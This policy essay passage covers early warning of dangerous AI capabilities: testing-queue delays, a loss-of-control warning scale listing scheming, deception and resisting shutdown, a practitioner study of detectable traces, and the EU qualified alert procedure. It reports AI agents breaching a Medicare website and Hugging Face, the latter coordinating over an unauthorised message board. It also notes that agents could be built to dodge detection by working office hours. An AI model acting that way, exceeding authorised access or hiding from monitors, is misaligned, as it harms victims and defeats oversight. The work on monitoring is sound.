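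Britain went through most of this routine quickly in April 2026. AISI published its tests of Claude Mythos six days after the developer announced the model, and the government then wrote to business leaders, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. But the signal was the developer's own announcement, and AISI very probably had the model beforehand. A signal that starts as a forum post or a line of code would take much longer to lead to a test.

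### Why busy testers are slow to respond

Alarms often have to wait for a free team. Suppose that an institute has one team, that every test takes the same time s, and that alarms arrive at random. A standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before a test starts as

W = s × ρ / (2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of the time that the team is busy. If tests take a week and the team is busy half the time, an alarm waits half a week on average. At 80% the wait is two weeks, and at 90% it is four and a half. CAISI usually reports on a Chinese model within five weeks of its release, so a team that is busy 90% of the time would use up nearly the whole of that period before starting.

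Spare capacity therefore matters as much as good scanning, although a manager may find it hard to justify a team that is idle half the time. The alternative is to handle urgent alarms first, which works only if the analysts can tell which those are.

Language models can speed up triage. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI do the first search and people check what it flags and decide what to pass on. The study of posts on X worked roughly this way. Reproduction can also be quick if anyone can download the model. The final decision is harder to speed up, unless officials have agreed beforehand on what evidence they need.

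### Measurement by governments

In an early proposal, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that governments should measure AI continuously because the usual method of convening experts was too slow and irregular. Officials would track publications, benchmark scores and the computing power behind new systems, and would test products already on sale. They would get only the information available to an ordinary customer, so the plan relied largely on public sources.

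Whittlestone and Clark expected such measurements to provide early warning. For example, a sudden increase in research on AI for cyberattacks might lead a government to spend more on defence. They pointed out that the AI systems affecting society in 2021 had been in development for well over a decade, which gave governments plenty of time to notice them. Governments now have less time. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which was much better at hacking, only 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2. A government could hardly have approved a new research budget in that time.

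Their warning about organisation has held up better. They feared that a government would set up a measuring body with little connection to decision-makers, and they recommended starting with small projects for officials who had already said what they needed. The Bank of England's horizon scanning seems to have later had a similar weakness.

### Warning levels for loss of control

In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, take a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks and apply it to loss of control. Loss of control means that an AI system goes beyond its authorised limits and its operators can no longer stop it or undo what it does. This is narrower than dangerous capability, since a model that follows a criminal's instructions to help break into a bank is dangerous but still under someone's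 control.

The method separates indicators, which are kinds of behaviour to look for, from indications, which are documented cases of that behaviour. There are seven indicators:

- scheming
- deception
- manipulation of people
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- competently pursuing the wrong goal
- gradually drifting away from safe behaviour

The indications then determine a warning level.

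| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or ordinary use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Several research findings on the same indicator, or isolated incidents in ordinary use |
| 3, high | Similar incidents across different deployments, two or more indicators in one system, or indications that become more frequent or sophisticated |
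| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety measures |
| 5, emergency | Failed controls, ineffective corrections and large-scale harm, or a system that pursues its own goals with effects that spread through critical infrastructure |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level. The 698 incidents in the study of posts on X seem to fit Level 3, since users of several products reported similar behaviour. The break-in at Hugging Face in July had some features of Level 4, including a real victim and agents that communicated through an unauthorised message board. But it was a single case, and the definitions don't specify how many incidents count as "widespread", so two careful analysts could easily choose different levels.

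The bigger problem for early warning is that the higher levels depend on incidents that have already happened. A new model that could break into hospital networks but hadn't yet done so would leave the level unchanged. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that by Level 4 the systems may already be in large-scale use. They also leave practical countermeasures to later publications, so an official who learned that the level had risen from 2 to 3 would still have to work out what to do.

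### What 14 practitioners thought public sources could detect

Bollinger and colleagues also study loss of control. For Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, they interviewed 14 anonymous participants from fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and open-source investigation, then listed 12 traces that an uncontrolled AI system might leave and rated each for feasibility and value.

The study rates only two traces high on both value and feasibility of detection: transcripts in which users report manipulative or disobedient behaviour, and work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task required. Detecting an AI system copying itself to other computers would be very valuable, but the study rates the feasibility as low unless regulators can obtain private data. These ratings are expert judgements that nobody has been able to test, because no loss of control, as the study defines it,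 has been confirmed.

Bollinger and colleagues conclude that public sources can complement closed ones but can't replace them. Public sources alone can't detect loss of control in real time or with much confidence, because the best evidence is in places like company logs, billing records and network traffic. The study is a little inconsistent about self-copying. It lists detecting it among three priorities that don't depend on help from AI companies or security agencies, but also rates its feasibility as low. The low rating is more convincing, since much of the relevant network data is private.

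The study proposes an international monitoring network that would be independent of AI companies and could start with money from charities. National governments, AI institutes, universities and individual investigators could all contribute. The network would only monitor, leaving regulation and emergency response to others, which would help keep it independent. However, its warnings would still need to reach someone who could order a test.

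All three proposals say more about how to collect evidence than about who must act on it. The two on loss of control also don't transfer directly to hacking or biology, because none of the seven indicators measures how good a model is at a dangerous task. Their most useful idea for capability scanning is to define in advance the signs to look for and how much each one counts.

### Europe's qualified alert

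Most legal duties to report AI incidents start with the company rather than with a public signal. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached an Australian Medicare statistics website, then waited a month before emailing the government at a general public inbox. From the beginning of 2027, new laws in New York and Illinois will require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. But according to Fischer and Presta, no AI breakout so far has clearly met the legal definition of such an incident.

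The EU's AI Act has a more direct route from a public signal to a test, called a qualified alert. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts sends this formal warning to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel must have reason to suspect either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with "systemic risk".

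Outsiders can sometimes check the second ground with public figures. The Act presumes that a model meets the conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate for training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. A model that uses 40 billion parameters per token and trains on 50 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, just over the line. Developers of open-weight models often publish both numbers. But passing the line shows only that a model is large, so the first ground is more relevant to a sudden rise in hacking ability.

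*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for alerts. Panel members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative and can use information they have gathered themselves, under *Article 90* of the Act, so a preprint or a user's post could form part of the case. More than half of the members must approve the alert, which means at least 31 if all 60 places are filled.

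The AI Office then has two weeks to close the alert or use its powers, which include demanding documents and evaluating the model. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start only when that information arrives. The Office must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before acting.

Even if the panel drafted and approved an alert in one week, the AI Office could take until the end of the third week to decide on a test. By contrast, CAISI published its two fastest evaluations of Chinese models within a week of release. A qualified alert is therefore a slow way to start a first test, but it can lead to an evaluation that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill, which AISI needs for access to closed models. Farrell, an analyst whose work is summarised in The EU AI Act Newsletter, recommends combining British technical expertise with the EU's legal powers.

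The panel doesn't appear to have sent an alert so far. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025, a year before it gained full investigative powers. But the Commission didn't appoint the panel until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so nobody could send alerts for the first ten months of that period.

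The panel later held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission. It also contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November. That account doesn't mention a qualified alert, but the panel may still have sent one, because the Commission doesn't require the panel's secretariat to publish alerts.

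The AI Office can also act without an alert. After OpenAI reported the break-in at Hugging Face, the office judged the company's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. That signal was an attack with a known victim, which was much harder to overlook than a worrying preprint.

Britain's AISI has supported public-source scanning by funding the study of posts on X. This is a good start, but an institute also needs a rule for deciding which results lead to a test.

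### An indicator sheet for one ability

Such a rule could fit on one page. The sheet below is an invented example, and its thresholds are starting points for discussion. It is meant to warn that an open-weight model can finish "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network, in at least half of its attempts. In July 2026, Kimi K3 finished it in one attempt in ten.

| Public indicator | Threshold | What it triggers | Who decides |
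|---|---|---|---|
| Official test of a closed model | The model finishes the simulation in at least half its attempts | Monthly tests of the best open-weight model, starting four months later | Head of hacking tests |
| Code for a new model | A new design from one of the three developers with the best open-weight models at hacking | Testers make sure that they can run the design | Duty analyst |
| Unnamed model online | It beats the best open-weight model by 20 points on 50 private exercises | Five attempts at the simulation within two days | Head of hacking tests |
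| Developer's announcement | An ExploitBench score at least 1.5 times that of the best open-weight model, or a delay to the weights because of hacking risk | Twenty attempts within a week | Head of hacking tests |
| Users' posts after release | Two unconnected users publish full logs of a complete attack on a practice network | Testers repeat the attack with the users' tools within three days, then make twenty attempts | Head of hacking tests |

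The four-month delay in the first row comes from AISI's estimate that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. The stronger version of Mythos finished the simulation in six of ten attempts in May 2026, so on this estimate an open-weight model might do as well between September and December. The 20-point threshold for unnamed models is high because, with only 50 exercises, two equally good models could easily differ by almost that much by chance. Testers would have to replace the exercises after testing an unnamed model, since its unknown developer might keep a copy.

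The twenty attempts need a pass mark too. Suppose the institute raises the alarm if at least 7 succeed. It would then miss a model with a true success rate of 50% about 6% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 10% would cause a false alarm about 0.2% of the time. Using ten attempts and a pass mark of 3 would save little work and leave the chance of missing the better model nearly the same, but it would raise the false-alarm rate to about 7%.

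If the model passes the test, the institute's director would tell the national cybersecurity agency the same day. The agency's head would then have 48 hours to decide whether to warn hospitals, banks and other likely targets. Unless these people are named beforehand, officials may spend the first few days working out whose decision it is.

Recent models offer a rough check on the sheet. Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3 on 14 August would have met both parts of the fourth threshold. Xi was comparing GLM-5.3 with another model online by 23 August, so testers could have finished a week of attempts by 30 August. CAISI published its report 18 days later, though it may well have had its own results by 30 August.

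The code indicator would probably have missed GLM-5.3, because that model reused an existing base. It would have been useful for DeepSeek V4 if DeepSeek met the "top three" condition. The code appeared three months before the release, but the wait would have done little harm because testers following the sheet would only have prepared, not reserved computers. Kimi K3's ExploitBench score was about a third higher than the previous open-weight leader's, too small an increase to trigger the fourth row. That is the right result for this sheet, because K3 was still far from finishing half its attempts, but an institute that wanted to know about the first success would need a lower threshold.

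### Would companies learn what to hide?

A company that reads the sheet could keep its code private until launch and leave hacking scores out of its announcement. Z.ai has already done the second, for whatever reason, by publishing no hacking results for GLM-5.2. Someone interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues described a similar problem with AI agents. One agent had worked on a code platform for 56 hours without a break, which no human could do, but the interviewee thought people were probably already designing around this clue. They could do so by having agents work only office hours and take days off.

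This is a good reason not to depend on clues that a company can easily remove. But once a company releases a model's weights, it can't stop users from testing the model and posting what they find. An institute can also run its own tests, even if every earlier indicator has failed. Companies want publicity for strong results too, so many will keep announcing them. The objection is much stronger for signs that appear before release than for those that appear afterwards.

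An institute could also publish the kinds of sign it looks for while keeping the exact thresholds and test questions private. Outsiders then couldn't tell whether it had changed the thresholds after seeing the results. A hash, the kind of short code that revealed the title of Anthropic's lattice paper, would solve this. The institute would publish a hash of the full sheet at the start of the year and the sheet itself at the end, and anyone could check that the two matched. It should add a long random number to the text before computing the hash, so that nobody could find the thresholds by guessing.

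### Could a warning spread the ability?

Publicity might also help attackers. If an institute announces that an open-weight model is unusually good at breaking into networks, criminals learn which model to try. With a closed model, the developer can tighten its safeguards or block suspicious users before the announcement. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so defenders can only use the time before the announcement to repair their own systems.

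The risk also depends on how much the warning reveals. An institute could publish a success rate without the prompts or tools that produced it, much as AISI already withholds the details of its most sensitive tests. It could also tell the makers of vulnerable software first, as Anthropic did with the flaws that Mythos found. In biology, a warning can point to a specific kind of help, and defences take years to build, so a private warning to officials may be better even when the original signal was public.

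Saying nothing publicly can also do harm. Officials and large companies may hear about a danger privately, but a small hospital usually won't, and attackers can read the same forums as the scanners. Once users have posted a working attack, an official warning gives determined criminals little they couldn't already find, and it may be how many defenders first learn of the problem.

Even a careful warning can reveal more than intended, as the NSA's appeal on encryption did. An institute would give away similar clues if it announced a special test every time it received an alarm. It could avoid this by testing several models every month, whether or not it had received one, so that nobody could infer an alarm from a test.
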